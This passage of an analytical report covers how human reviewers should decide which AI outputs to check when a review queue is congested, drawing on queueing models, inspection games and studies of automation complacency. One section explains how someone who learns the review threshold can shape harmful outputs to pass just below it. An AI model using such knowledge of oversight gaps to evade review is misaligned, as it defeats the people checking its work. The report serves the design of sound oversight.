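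In the baseline example of Bartolucci and Vivo, this starting price averages 0.57. It is zero when nothing is waiting, about 1 when one output is waiting and about 2 when two are. An output with a perceived risk of 0.40 deserves 37 minutes of checking if nothing else is waiting, 10 minutes if one output is waiting, and none if two are. (The change is this abrupt because an escaped error in the example costs only as much as keeping one output waiting for four hours.)

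This calculation assumes that the reviewer returns to her average pace afterwards. In fact, she would keep checking less while the queue was long, so it would clear sooner and each check would cause somewhat less total delay. A full answer requires solving for the current decision and all later ones together.

### The cost of one more task in the queue

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) does this for a slightly different arrangement. An AI either decides a task itself or sends it to a queue that several human reviewers share. In the model, the reviewers always get the answer right. When a task arrives, the system has an estimate of its risk and a count of the tasks the reviewers already have.

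Sending a task to a person costs a fixed fee, f, for the work of reviewing it. It also makes the queue longer. Let V(n) be the expected future cost of running the system as well as possible from a backlog of n. One more task raises that cost by Δ(n) = V(n+1) − V(n). If the expected loss from leaving the task to the AI is Kπ, a person should review it when

Kπ ≥ f + Δ(n)

which gives a review threshold of

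π*(n) = (f + Δ(n))/K

This is the rule for a perfect check of fixed length, with Δ(n) replacing θt and a fee added. Wang and Rachev let the loss be any increasing function of the AI's risk score, and Kπ is the simplest case.

The threshold rises with the backlog because Δ(n) does. A task that joins a longer queue waits longer itself. It also delays more later tasks, because it holds up new arrivals until the reviewers catch up, and catching up takes longer when the queue is longer.

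Wang and Rachev's proof of this relies on the claim that the lower of two convex costs is convex, which is false in general. The conclusion is still correct. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves the same property for a similar queue, in which a language model passes doubtful questions to human experts.

Wang and Rachev's example is a content moderation system that receives 10 tasks a minute and has five reviewers, who each finish 1.2 tasks a minute. A review costs 2, and each task in the backlog costs 0.5 a minute. Risk scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.29. Leaving a task to the AI costs, on average, 60 times the square of its score. Solving their equation with these numbers gives the following thresholds:

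| Backlog (n) | Cost of one more task, Δ(n) | Threshold (risk score) | New tasks sent to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 54% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 43% |
| 15 | 4.2 | 0.32 | 37% |

At a backlog of five, every reviewer is busy but no task is waiting. The threshold has already risen, because the next task will have to wait.

### When the AI becomes less reliable

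The AI's error rate can change while its risk scores stay the same, for example when users start posting a new kind of content. Wang and Rachev call this reliability drift. In their example, the AI is reliable for 20 minutes at a time on average and then unreliable for 5. The penalty for letting the AI decide a task is 50 times the square of the task's risk score in a reliable spell and 100 times in an unreliable one.

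When the AI drifts into an unreliable spell, leaving a task to it is riskier, which is a reason to send people tasks with lower scores. But more tasks then need a person, so the queue is likely to grow and Δ(n) rises, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Suppose the fee and Δ(n) together come to 3.7. The threshold is then a score of 0.27 in a reliable spell, and it would be 0.19 in an unreliable one if Δ(n) stayed the same. Δ(n) would have to rise enough to double the total to 7.4 to bring the threshold back to 0.27.

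The general condition is that, at the current cutoff, the extra loss from leaving a task to the AI is at least as large as the rise in Δ(n). Wang and Rachev make the much stronger assumption that this holds at every score. Their own example violates that assumption if drift raises Δ(n) at all, because a task with a score of zero causes no loss in either kind of spell. Their proof needs the condition only at the cutoff, where it is easier to meet.

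The cutoff on the AI's score falls, but the threshold on the actual risk of error, π*, rises slightly because Δ(n) has risen and K has not. A reviewer who knows that the AI has become less reliable, and has already raised her estimates of π, should therefore not lower π* too. She will still check more outputs, because more of them now have an estimated risk above π*.

The model also assumes that the system detects drift as soon as it begins. Wang and Rachev suggest running statistical tests on incoming tasks to detect it, but such tests take time and can miss a change.

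### When no threshold is enough

As described so far, the threshold can rise until people review almost nothing. To prevent this, an organisation may limit how much risk it leaves to the AI. Every task above that limit must then go to a person, however long the queue is.

Wang and Rachev show that a policy can meet the limit with a finite queue only if reviewers can keep up with the compulsory reviews. For each level of AI reliability, they multiply the arrival rate by the share of tasks above the limit. They then average the results, weighted by the share of time the AI spends at each level. If this average is below the reviewers' capacity, such a policy exists. If it is above, every policy either breaks the limit or lets the queue grow forever.

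Suppose the organisation in the example accepts an average loss of about 0.6 per arriving task from the AI's decisions. It can then leave tasks scoring below 0.25 to the AI in reliable spells and those scoring below 0.20 in unreliable ones. People must review 5.3 tasks a minute in reliable spells and 6.6 in unreliable ones, for an average of 5.6. The five reviewers can finish 6.0 a minute, so they fall behind in each unreliable spell and catch up afterwards. If arrivals rose by 8%, to 10.8 a minute, the average would exceed 6.0, and the queue would keep growing under any threshold that met the limit.

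The theorem guarantees only a finite queue, which can still be long just inside this boundary. Reviewers who must handle 5.6 tasks a minute out of a possible 6.0 are already busy 93% of the time.

A team may not notice when its compulsory review work exceeds its capacity. If its threshold rises with the backlog and has no upper limit, the queue stays fairly short because increasingly risky tasks go through without review. The manager can't detect the problem from the length of the queue, and has to compare the compulsory work with capacity directly.

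### How much a moving threshold saves

Wang and Rachev simulated 10,000 minutes of their example under three policies:

| Policy | Average total cost | Average backlog | Severe-error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold follows the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold follows the backlog and AI reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The full policy costs 55% less than the fixed threshold, and nearly all of that saving comes from adjusting the threshold to the backlog. Adjusting it to reliability as well saves only another 3.5%, although it almost halves the rate of severe errors, a term that Wang and Rachev do not define.

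These figures are poor evidence for a moving threshold, because the fixed threshold was badly chosen. Wang and Rachev write that it "builds up massive queues" during bursts of arrivals, but its average backlog was 0.22 tasks, by far the shortest of the three. A review takes 50 seconds on average, so a backlog that short means people reviewed only about 3% of tasks. The high cost came from errors in the tasks they didn't review. The stated parameters give a cost of about 64 a minute with no human review, so the fixed threshold was only slightly better than having no reviewers.

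Wang and Rachev say they searched for the best fixed threshold. With their parameters, however, a fixed threshold of 0.27 would send about half of all tasks to review and cost about 22 a minute, less than any policy in the table. The full policy is supposed to be optimal and could have kept its threshold at 0.27 throughout, so at least part of the table must be wrong. The paper also gives the total review capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 each would make it 6.0. This error doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the fixed threshold would cost even less with more capacity.

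Solving the model directly gives a fairer comparison. With a capacity of 6.0, the best threshold that adjusts to the backlog costs about 21.7 a minute, compared with 22.2 for the best fixed one. This saves 2% to 3%, so a team with steady arrivals and a well-chosen fixed threshold would gain little from adjusting it hourly.

Adjusting the threshold helps more when the load changes. If arrivals rose to 13 a minute for an afternoon, a fixed threshold of 0.27 would send reviewers 6.3 tasks a minute, and the backlog would grow until the surge ended. A threshold that adjusts to the backlog would rise until the reviewers could keep up.

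Lykouris and Weng (2024) focus on changing loads of this kind in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Under their rule, when a post arrives, the system estimates the loss that a human review could avoid, which is the expected loss per period multiplied by the number of periods for which people will see the post. It sends the post to review if this loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

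For example, suppose there is one type of post, which stays in view for 100 periods and would cause an expected loss of 1 per period without review. The formula for the weight gives 0.1, so the system sends a new post to review as long as no more than ten are waiting. If the expected loss were only 0.3 per period, it would stop sending posts once more than three were waiting. The system needs no forecast of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be working.

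In the worst case, every post falls just below a fixed threshold, and reviewers sit idle while the AI makes avoidable mistakes. Sending every post to reviewers also fails if posts arrive faster than they can handle them. Under either policy, the extra loss compared with an ideal allocation of reviewers can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay in view 100 times as long, the limit on the extra loss is about 10 times as high. Because these are worst-case results, they favor a moving threshold much more than the steady example does.

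### Stopping partway through a check

These policies determine once, when a task arrives, whether a person will see it. A reviewer can also change her mind during a check, as she learns more about the output and the queue grows.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models this for diagnostic services, where someone runs a series of imperfect tests to find out which of two types a customer is. After each test, she can give a diagnosis or run another test while everyone else waits. The best policy is to continue only while her belief about the customer's type lies within a certain range, outside which she is sure enough to stop.

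The range narrows as congestion grows. For instance, an engineer reviewing code with an empty queue might keep testing while she thinks the chance of a bug is between 5% and 70%. With a long queue, she might keep testing only while she thinks it is between 20% and 50%. She would then approve some changes and send others back after less testing than on a quiet day. Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold covers only the decision to approve, so it doesn't account for changes being sent back sooner.

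Under some further conditions, the range also narrows with each test she runs. It is also narrower when the typical customer is harder to classify in advance, presumably because the people in the queue will then need more tests too.

A long queue can even justify a decision that contradicts the test result. Suppose one change in ten contains a bug, and a quick test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the test indicates a bug, the chance that there is one is still only 31%. An engineer with a short queue would run a second test, but if the queue is long and wrongly approving a change is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, she may do better to approve it immediately. A later auditor would probably call that decision careless, since her only test indicated a bug.

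A follow-up, *Search Under Accumulated Pressure* (Alizamir, De Véricourt and Sun, 2022), studies the same choice between stopping and gathering more information when unattended tasks pile up. Both papers are about what a decision-maker should do, not whether real reviewers adjust in this way.

### Learning only from checked outputs

All of these rules need an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, and human review is often the only source of one. Raising the threshold in busy periods therefore also means collecting less data on the kinds of outputs that are no longer checked. The data that reviewers do collect arrives late, because each output waits in the queue before someone reviews it.

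Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this fails badly. A platform receives text posts, half of which are harmful, and later also videos, of which 95% are harmful. The AI knows the figures for text but has to learn about videos from human reviews. Text posts stay in view for 96 times as long as videos, so reviewing a text post prevents more harm, and the system lets the text queue grow much longer. Reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue, so they almost certainly never review a video. The AI therefore gets no evidence that videos are harmful and leaves all of them online.

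When the AI's estimates are uncertain, the system in this example already leans toward review, a standard way to encourage learning. This puts videos in the queue but doesn't move them to the front. Lykouris and Weng address this by having people first review posts of types the AI is still unsure about. Only one such post may be in the queue at a time, so learning never takes up much of the reviewers' capacity.

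Saketos and colleagues study the same difficulty with a language model whose answers come with a confidence level. If the first few reviews at some level happen to find correct answers, the system may treat all answers at that level as safe and stop sending them to experts, so it gets no more evidence that could correct a mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy for each level that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. It sends more answers to experts at first and fewer as evidence builds up, while still accounting for the queue.

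They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using small Qwen models. For each question the model produced 20 answers, and they used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. With the costs they chose, an expert should see an answer only if its chance of being wrong is above about 31%, even when the queue is empty.

On the mathematics problems, agreement was a useful guide to accuracy, and a policy that relied on agreement alone did about as well as the basic algorithm. On the medical questions, agreement was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one, and the agreement policy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning algorithm. A team that sets a careful threshold on an unreliable risk score could lose far more from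 the score's errors than it gains by adjusting the threshold to the backlog.

In a further test on the medical questions, Saketos and colleagues varied how fast the experts answered. Taking account of the queue brought no benefit when the experts could answer each question before the next one arrived, but ignoring it led to worse results when they were slower and questions piled up.

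## Testing the model's assumptions against a real queue

The threshold formula depends on assumptions about the reviewer, the queue and the errors, any of which may not hold for a real team. Some failed assumptions only change the numbers, while others remove the reason for skipping a check. A team could detect most of them using records it already keeps or could start keeping.

### The quick look is informative

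For the rule to work, the reviewer's estimates of risk must rank the outputs correctly and also be right on average.

Suppose a reviewer ranks outputs well by risk but estimates every risk at half its true value. Her threshold is then in effect twice as high as it should be, so she checks the same outputs as a reviewer whose time is twice as valuable.

Suppose the quick look tells her nothing. In the example of 100 outputs with K = 10 and κ = 2, she would assign every output the average risk of 0.072. At θ = 1 she would check each one for 11 minutes. This would take 18 hours, about as long as before, but 5.0 errors would escape instead of 3.2. At θ = 4 she would check nothing, and all 7.2 errors would escape.

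Reviewers of AI-written code seem to have trouble with the quick look. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) reports that coding agents don't mark the uncertain parts of their code, so reviewers end up reading every line. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, participants who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logical errors in code labelled as AI-written. Two reviewers can therefore assign different risks to the same output, in which case at least one of them has misjudged it.

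A machine score may do better. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes a score that can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause production incidents. A flagged change is then more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Meta relaxed its cutoff so that the safest half of changes could qualify for automated approval, up from the safest quarter. Changes that went through the automated system caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Meta had selected them for low risk, so the lower rate shows that the screening works but doesn't rule out that human reviewers would have caught problems in them. A percentile cutoff only requires the score to rank changes correctly, which is easier than correctly estimating each change's probability of causing an incident. But if all changes became riskier, the safest half would still qualify.

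To test the estimates, a team can write each one down before review starts and compare it with what a full check finds. The sample must include outputs that reviewers would normally pass. Otherwise the team sees outcomes for only one kind of decision, as when a court can observe only the defendants it releases. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a study of basketball refereeing, calls this the problem of selective labels. If the team fully checks a random one in 20 of the passed outputs, each error it finds there represents about 20 among all the passed outputs. A small sample gives only a rough error rate. For example, four errors in 200 checks are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%.

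### An escaped error costs the same at any load

The basic rule compares θ, the burden of checking, with K, the loss from an escaped error. Only θ rises with congestion, so the threshold can rise without limit. But Bartolucci and Vivo allow K to include correction time, and in their model escaped errors come back to the same team. If a long queue makes an hour of checking more burdensome, it does the same to an hour of repairs.

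To correct for this, let K stand only for losses outside the team, such as harm to a customer. A repair takes μ_R hours on average, and each hour costs θ, so the full loss is K + θμ_R. The expected cost of checking for r hours becomes

θr + (K + θμ_R)πe^(−κr)

and setting the derivative to zero at r = 0 gives the threshold

π* = θ/(κ(K + θμ_R))

When θ is small, this is close to the old formula. As θ grows, K matters less and less, and the threshold approaches a ceiling that it can never exceed:

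1/(κμ_R)

With κ at 2 per hour and repairs averaging 1.5 hours, the ceiling is one third. At risks above that, checking saves the team time. For an output with a risk of 0.50, six minutes of checking reduce the chance of an escaped error by 9 percentage points, which saves 8 minutes of repairs on average. Skipping the check would make the queue longer, so a long queue is no reason to skip it. If the risk is 0.20, the same six minutes save only about 3 minutes of repairs, so skipping the check frees up time.

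The correction makes a large difference to the thresholds in Bartolucci and Vivo's example:

| Price of reviewer time (θ) | Threshold with K fixed | Threshold with repairs priced at θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.426 (baseline mix) | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 1.316 (riskier mix) | 0.329 | 0.166 |
| 5.8 (riskier mix, nobody checking) | 1.45 | 0.27 |

The last column is a rough calculation that does not appear in their paper. It treats K = 2 as outside loss only and keeps the old prices, although a different threshold would change them. It also ignores the second moment, q. Including q would lower these thresholds further, because one long repair holds up the queue more than several short checks do. If K = 2 already included repairs at the baseline price, the outside loss would be 1.36, and the threshold for the riskier mix would be about 0.20.

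Congestion still raises the threshold, but the riskier mix now doubles it instead of tripling it. The trap in which nobody checks anything also disappears. About 90% of outputs in the riskier mix have a risk above one third, and a team that accounted correctly for repairs would check all of those at any load.

For a check of fixed length t that catches a share d of errors, the ceiling is t/(dμ_R). A half-hour check that catches 60% of errors has a ceiling of 0.56. The ceiling has no effect if repairs are quick. For example, with κ at 2 and repairs of 20 minutes, it would be 1.5, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

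These results depend on who does the repairs and when. If errors fall on customers or other teams, reviewers save time with every check they skip, and there is no ceiling. If half of the repair work comes back to the reviewers, the ceiling doubles to two thirds. A team's threshold can also temporarily go above the ceiling if it skips checks in the last week of a quarter and makes the repairs in a quiet week afterwards, when each hour of repair is less of a burden. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that pushing errors onto customers, other teams or later reporting periods makes AI look cheaper than it is.

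They also point out that careful review may catch the worst errors first. If so, the first few minutes of a check are worth more than the formula implies, and the threshold should be lower.

A team therefore needs to know who repaired each escaped error and how long it took. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes part of such a record at the streaming service Prime Video, where engineers must write a report after an incident and link the changes that caused it. The researchers started from 377 reports, which teams had formatted so inconsistently that the researchers needed a language model and a manual check by experts to extract the links. Incident reports also leave out small repairs, which could make up much of the total.

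### Reviewers care about other people's delays

The loss that θ measures falls on everyone in the queue, and a reviewer has a reason to act on it only if some of it falls on her. Wang and Rachev avoid this problem by having a system manager choose the threshold that minimises total loss. When reviewers choose the threshold themselves, it depends on what they personally lose from delays and errors. A reviewer blamed for errors but never for delays will check nearly everything, however long the queue. If managers count her approvals and nobody traces errors back to her, she has little reason to check anything, even when the queue is empty.

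A quota creates time pressure whatever the backlog. A reviewer who must approve 20 outputs a day will hurry at four in the afternoon if she has done only 12, and can take her time once she has done 20. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. The queueing model predicts the same behaviour under a long queue, but here the pressure comes from the time allowance and would remain if the backlog disappeared.

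Personal liability has the opposite effect, but only for errors that someone traces to the reviewer. If an escaped error costs £1,000 and she pays the full amount for one error in five, her expected loss is £200 per error, so her threshold is five times as high as it should be.

The law may not specify how much time she should take. Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. These duties apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions. Naito observes that such oversight mandates specify what reviewers must do but not how review capacity should keep up with volume.

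Someone also has to set c_w, the cost of delaying one output by an hour. The author of a waiting change, her manager and the customer may all give different figures. A manager can infer the figure reviewers are using from when they stop checking. Suppose they skip outputs with a risk below 0.20 when four others are waiting and utilisation is 80%. With K at £1,000 and κ at 2 per hour, this implies a price of 0.20 × £1,000 × 2, or £400, per hour of reviewer time. One hour of checking adds about 4/(1 − 0.8), or 20, hours of waiting, so the reviewers are acting as if c_w were £20. If the manager thinks the true figure is £2, then by that estimate the reviewers are skipping far too many checks.

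### The team is one pool

The formula for θ treats the team as a single reviewer with capacity C. In practice, each reviewer has her own queue, and the delay caused by an extra hour of her time depends on how busy she is. Suppose two reviewers each need 30 minutes per change on average, but one receives 1.0 change an hour and the other 1.9. In the simple textbook case, if neither shortens her checks, an extra hour of the first reviewer's time adds 1 hour of waiting for other changes, while an extra hour of the second's adds 361 hours. Treating the two as one reviewer who works twice as fast gives about 3.5 hours for both, so the first would check too little and the second far too much.

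Bartolucci and Vivo recommend reading C as the capacity of the scarcest group, often the senior reviewers. They expect AI to reduce junior staff's drafting but add to senior staff's checking.

Reviewers also differ in skill. A specialist who finds errors four times as fast as a generalist should have a threshold a quarter as high, other things being equal. Wang and Rachev likewise assume identical experts, though they say their results extend to some teams with mixed skills. The assumption is reasonable if most outputs could go to any reviewer. Assignment records will show how often reviewers take over each other's work and how many outputs only one person handles.

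### Outputs arrive independently

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula assumes that arrivals follow a Poisson process, in which one arrival tells you nothing about when the next will come. Kingman's approximation, from the early 1960s, allows for bursts. For C = 1, the average wait is

W ≈ ρ/(1−ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × τ

Here c_a² measures how uneven the arrivals are, as the variance of the gaps between arrivals divided by the square of the average gap. c_s² is the same measure for human time per output. When arrivals are Poisson, c_a² is 1 and the approximation becomes the exact formula. The approximation is most accurate when utilisation is high.

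Suppose a reviewer at 80% utilisation needs 30 minutes per change on average, and changes wait two hours for her. Coding agents then start submitting changes in groups. Each change has a two-thirds chance of bringing another with it, so groups average three. If the total number of changes stays the same, her utilisation stays at 80%, but c_a² rises from 1 to 5 and the wait rises to about six hours. The exact wait for groups of this kind is seven hours.

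Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to raise the value of reviewer time. A reviewer who sets her threshold from the current backlog already accounts for much of this, because she can see the outputs that have arrived. She will still underestimate the value if the burst continues, because the factor 1/(1−ρ) assumes that later outputs arrive at the average rate.

Submission times are enough to calculate c_a², but c_a² can miss slow changes in the arrival rate. During a busy week at the end of a quarter, the gaps between submissions may look ordinary even though twice as many outputs are arriving, so weekly counts are worth comparing too. With Poisson arrivals, the variance of the weekly counts should be about equal to their mean.

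### Waiting does not change what arrives

The model holds the arrival rate fixed however long the queue becomes. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that customers who wait too long may give up, which shortens the queue, or contact the company again through another channel, which lengthens it. Colleagues may also bypass a slow review. If long waits drive work away, a check delays fewer outputs than the formula implies and θ is lower, while duplicate requests raise θ.

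A bigger problem for the model is that new work may fill any time the reviewers save. Suppose engineers hold their coding agents back when the wait exceeds two hours and submit more when it is shorter. If the reviewers raise their threshold, they will clear outputs faster, the engineers will submit more, and the wait will return to two hours. The team gets more outputs and more escaped errors, but no shorter waits. The value of the extra outputs might still justify skipping checks, but c_w doesn't measure it.

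Patent applicants respond to costs in this way, but they change the form of their applications more than the substance. Naito reports that after the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Specifications have been getting longer for two decades where extra length costs little. Organizations that use AI agents can also set the arrival rate directly. Meta limits each set of instructions for its code-editing agent to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day.

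Plotting daily submissions against waiting times can mislead, because busy days cause long waits. A change in waits caused by something other than demand, such as a reviewer's holiday, is better evidence. Counts of withdrawn, duplicated and unreviewed outputs would also help.

### Reviewers do not tire

In the model, κ is the same for the first check of the day and the fiftieth. If fatigue halves κ from 2 to 1, with K = 10 and θ = 1, the risk threshold for checking doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, so the reviewer should no longer check outputs with a risk between those values. But she should check an output with a risk of 0.30 for 66 minutes instead of 54, and twice as much risk remains afterward. At θ = 4, a tired reviewer should not check that output, though a fresh one would check it for 12 minutes.

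Checking also has a downside when nobody is waiting, because fatigue from a morning check can make later checks worse. The best threshold could then be above zero even with an empty queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which relies partly on simulation, argues that sending a person more AI actions to approve can make a system less safe once she is past her capacity, because she has less attention left for a dangerous action.

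The most direct test uses seeded errors, which are mistakes the organisation plants on purpose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how many of them reviewers catch, along with queue age, approvals per hour, time per item and how often reviewers override the AI. To isolate fatigue, a team should compare checks of similar length and difficulty at different points in a shift. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in the day in the same amount of time, κ has fallen, but it may not have if they catch fewer only because they spend less time. Naito suggests plotting error rates against daily workload for each type of task and keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise.

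### Nobody places errors on purpose

In the model, errors are accidental and the threshold doesn't affect where they occur. Bartolucci and Vivo note that this assumption is unsafe in security review, content moderation, fraud detection and litigation. Someone who learns which outputs go unchecked can make a harmful one look just safe enough to pass. Risk estimates slightly below the threshold then become less reliable, because attackers aim for that range. Even without malice, an engineer who knows that small changes go unread might split a large one into pieces.

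*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the branch of game theory that deals with this problem, which began with arms control in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the simple example of ticket checks on public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would buy tickets and the checks would waste money. If they checked nobody, passengers would stop buying tickets. Inspectors should therefore check at random, just often enough that cheating saves no money on average. This happens when the probability of being checked equals the fare divided by the fine, so with a €3 fare and a €60 fine, they should check 5% of passengers.

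The checks have to be unpredictable. In Munich, the checking rate was roughly what this formula recommends, yet fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual cheats recognised the inspectors and avoided them.

An attacker who plants an error in a review queue gains something if it gets through and is penalized if a reviewer catches it. Planting the error stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds the gain divided by the gain plus the penalty. If the penalty is 19 times the gain, a 5% chance of detection is enough. If checks catch only half of planted errors, reviewers have to check 10% of outputs to reach that chance. No amount of random checking deters an attacker who loses nothing when caught, such as one using a throwaway account, although it still stops some attempts.

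A fixed number of inspections creates a further difficulty, because an attacker may see when the inspections have run out. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) works out how to spread them over time. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for two days, and the attacker's penalty if caught equals his gain if not. She should inspect on the first day with a probability of only one third, because the attacker can act freely once she has used her inspection. A reviewer who always makes her one spot check first thing in the morning leaves the rest of the day unprotected. The inspector also does better if she can commit to her random schedule in advance. In von Stengel's model, the attacker then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A team could therefore publish how often it checks low-risk outputs, as long as nobody can predict which ones it will check.

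Where tampering is possible, every output should have some chance of being checked, and riskier outputs should have a higher chance. The results would also show whether anyone is exploiting the threshold, because exploitation would make harmful outputs unusually common just below it.

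## What studies show about checking under load

Bartolucci and Vivo predict that reviewers in a congested queue will approve more outputs of intermediate risk without checking them, since the safest outputs already go unchecked and the riskiest are still worth checking. A direct test would need three measurements for each output: the length of the queue, how risky the output looked to the reviewer, and how long the reviewer spent checking it. Nobody appears to have published all three for AI outputs, so there is no estimate of the risk level at which reviewers start checking, or of how much that level changes with load.

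Existing studies each cover part of the question. Laboratory researchers can control the load but usually study something simpler than an AI draft. Field studies cover real reviewers, but load, tools and company rules all change at once.

### Watching an automated monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main one, each person steered by hand, managed the fuel and watched an automated engine monitor to catch the malfunctions it missed. Each person did four 30-minute sessions. For some people the monitor was equally reliable throughout, and for others it switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes. In the other experiment, watching the monitor was the only task.

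| Share of missed malfunctions that people caught | Reliability varied | Reliability constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three tasks at once | 82% | 33% |
| Monitoring only | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Everyone in the top row had the same three tasks, so load cannot explain the 49-point gap between them. The gap appeared only after about 20 minutes, which suggests that people stopped watching a steady monitor closely only after some experience with it.

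The two rows differ in load, which reduced checking with both kinds of monitor. The two extra tasks lowered detection by a little under 20 points when the monitor's reliability varied, but by about 65 points when it was steady. A manager who sees more missed errors in busy weeks therefore can't conclude that workload is the whole cause.

Because the experiment had no queue, looking at the engine gauges did not keep other tasks waiting. It did take attention away from steering and fuel, a loss somewhat like θ. A detection rate of 33% also does not show by itself that people watched the monitor too little, since that depends on how much attention the other two tasks deserved.

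A reviewer of a very reliable AI may see a serious error only once in a long shift. In a later simulator experiment, the automation failed only once. People who did all three tasks were worse at noticing that failure than at noticing engine malfunctions without an automated monitor. More of them noticed the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Detection also fell over time among people who did only a simple visual watch-keeping task, so attention can fade even when load doesn't increase.

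*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. This makes field data hard to interpret, because the queueing model predicts less checking in busy periods, which is also when complacency is most likely.

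### Comparing people with the best rule

*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) provides the most relevant laboratory evidence on the queueing model. Participants diagnosed cases using tests that took time, while other cases piled up. Kremer and de Véricourt worked out when a perfectly rational person would stop testing at each level of congestion, and compared this with what participants did.

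People stopped testing too early when few cases were waiting, although another test would have caused little delay, and too late when many were waiting. When queues were long, it was sometimes best to diagnose without a test or before a test result came back, but people were slow to do either. Kremer and de Véricourt describe them as "insufficiently sensitive to congestion". As a result, they made more errors and had longer queues than necessary.

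It may seem odd that one habit can cause both problems, since more checking should reduce errors and less should reduce delay. The output with a perceived risk of 0.30 shows how it can happen. Suppose, as before, that an escaped error costs £1,000 and κ is 2 per hour. Half of these outputs arrive when an hour of reviewer time costs £100, and half when it costs £400. The best checking times are 54 minutes and 12 minutes. Another reviewer ignores the queue and spends 24 minutes on every one:

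| Average per output | Follows the rule | Always checks for 24 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking time | 33 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Cost of delay | £85 | £100 |
| Expected loss from errors | £125 | £135 |
| Total | £210 | £235 |

The second reviewer spends less time checking overall, but does too much of it when the queue is long and too little when it is short.

If reviewers of AI outputs behave like these participants, their threshold for checking changes less with load than the formula for π* implies. They check too little when the queue is short and they have no reason to skip anything, and too much when the backlog is long. Load would then explain some of the skipping in busy periods, but less than the model predicts. If unchecked approvals instead rise more steeply with the backlog than the model predicts, something besides the trade-off between delay and errors is probably affecting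 reviewers' decisions.

This result may not apply fully to reviewers. The participants worked under controlled conditions on a problem with a known best answer, whereas a reviewer has to guess how much harm a delay will do. Colleagues may also be asking her when she will get to their work, which could make her react more strongly to a queue than the participants did.

In another experiment, reported in *What's in a Queue?* (2026), people processed jobs from a queue, and the researchers used the time since the last job had arrived to measure how pressing the workload seemed. Completion times varied with this measure, as the researchers had expected, but error rates stayed between 10.2% and 13.1% with no clear trend (p = 0.59). This is a weak test of the queueing explanation because a recent arrival doesn't necessarily mean a long backlog, and these workers were doing jobs themselves, not deciding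 whether to check someone else's.

### How well people choose what to check

Selective checking helps only if people pick the outputs that contain errors. *U-Lens* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were allowed five checks on AI-written answers. Without help, they used an average of 1.75 of the five on targets that contained no error. With a tool that helps users deal with the AI's uncertainty, the average was 0.13.

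A check can be the right choice even if it finds nothing. Under the rule, a reviewer should check an output with a 0.10 risk of error if errors are serious enough, and nine in ten of those checks will find nothing. More worryingly, even after choosing what to check, unaided participants correctly judged whether the target was right only 62.5% of the time. Participants with the tool did so 72.5% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone had five checks, so the experiment can't show whether people choose differently when checks become scarcer.

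Reviewers can also spend time checking and catch very little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. In the model's terms, κ was low for those defects, even though a review log would still record the checks as completed.

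The same paper cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system was better at identifying its own doubtful answers. A team could therefore need about a quarter less review with one system than with another that is almost equally accurate.

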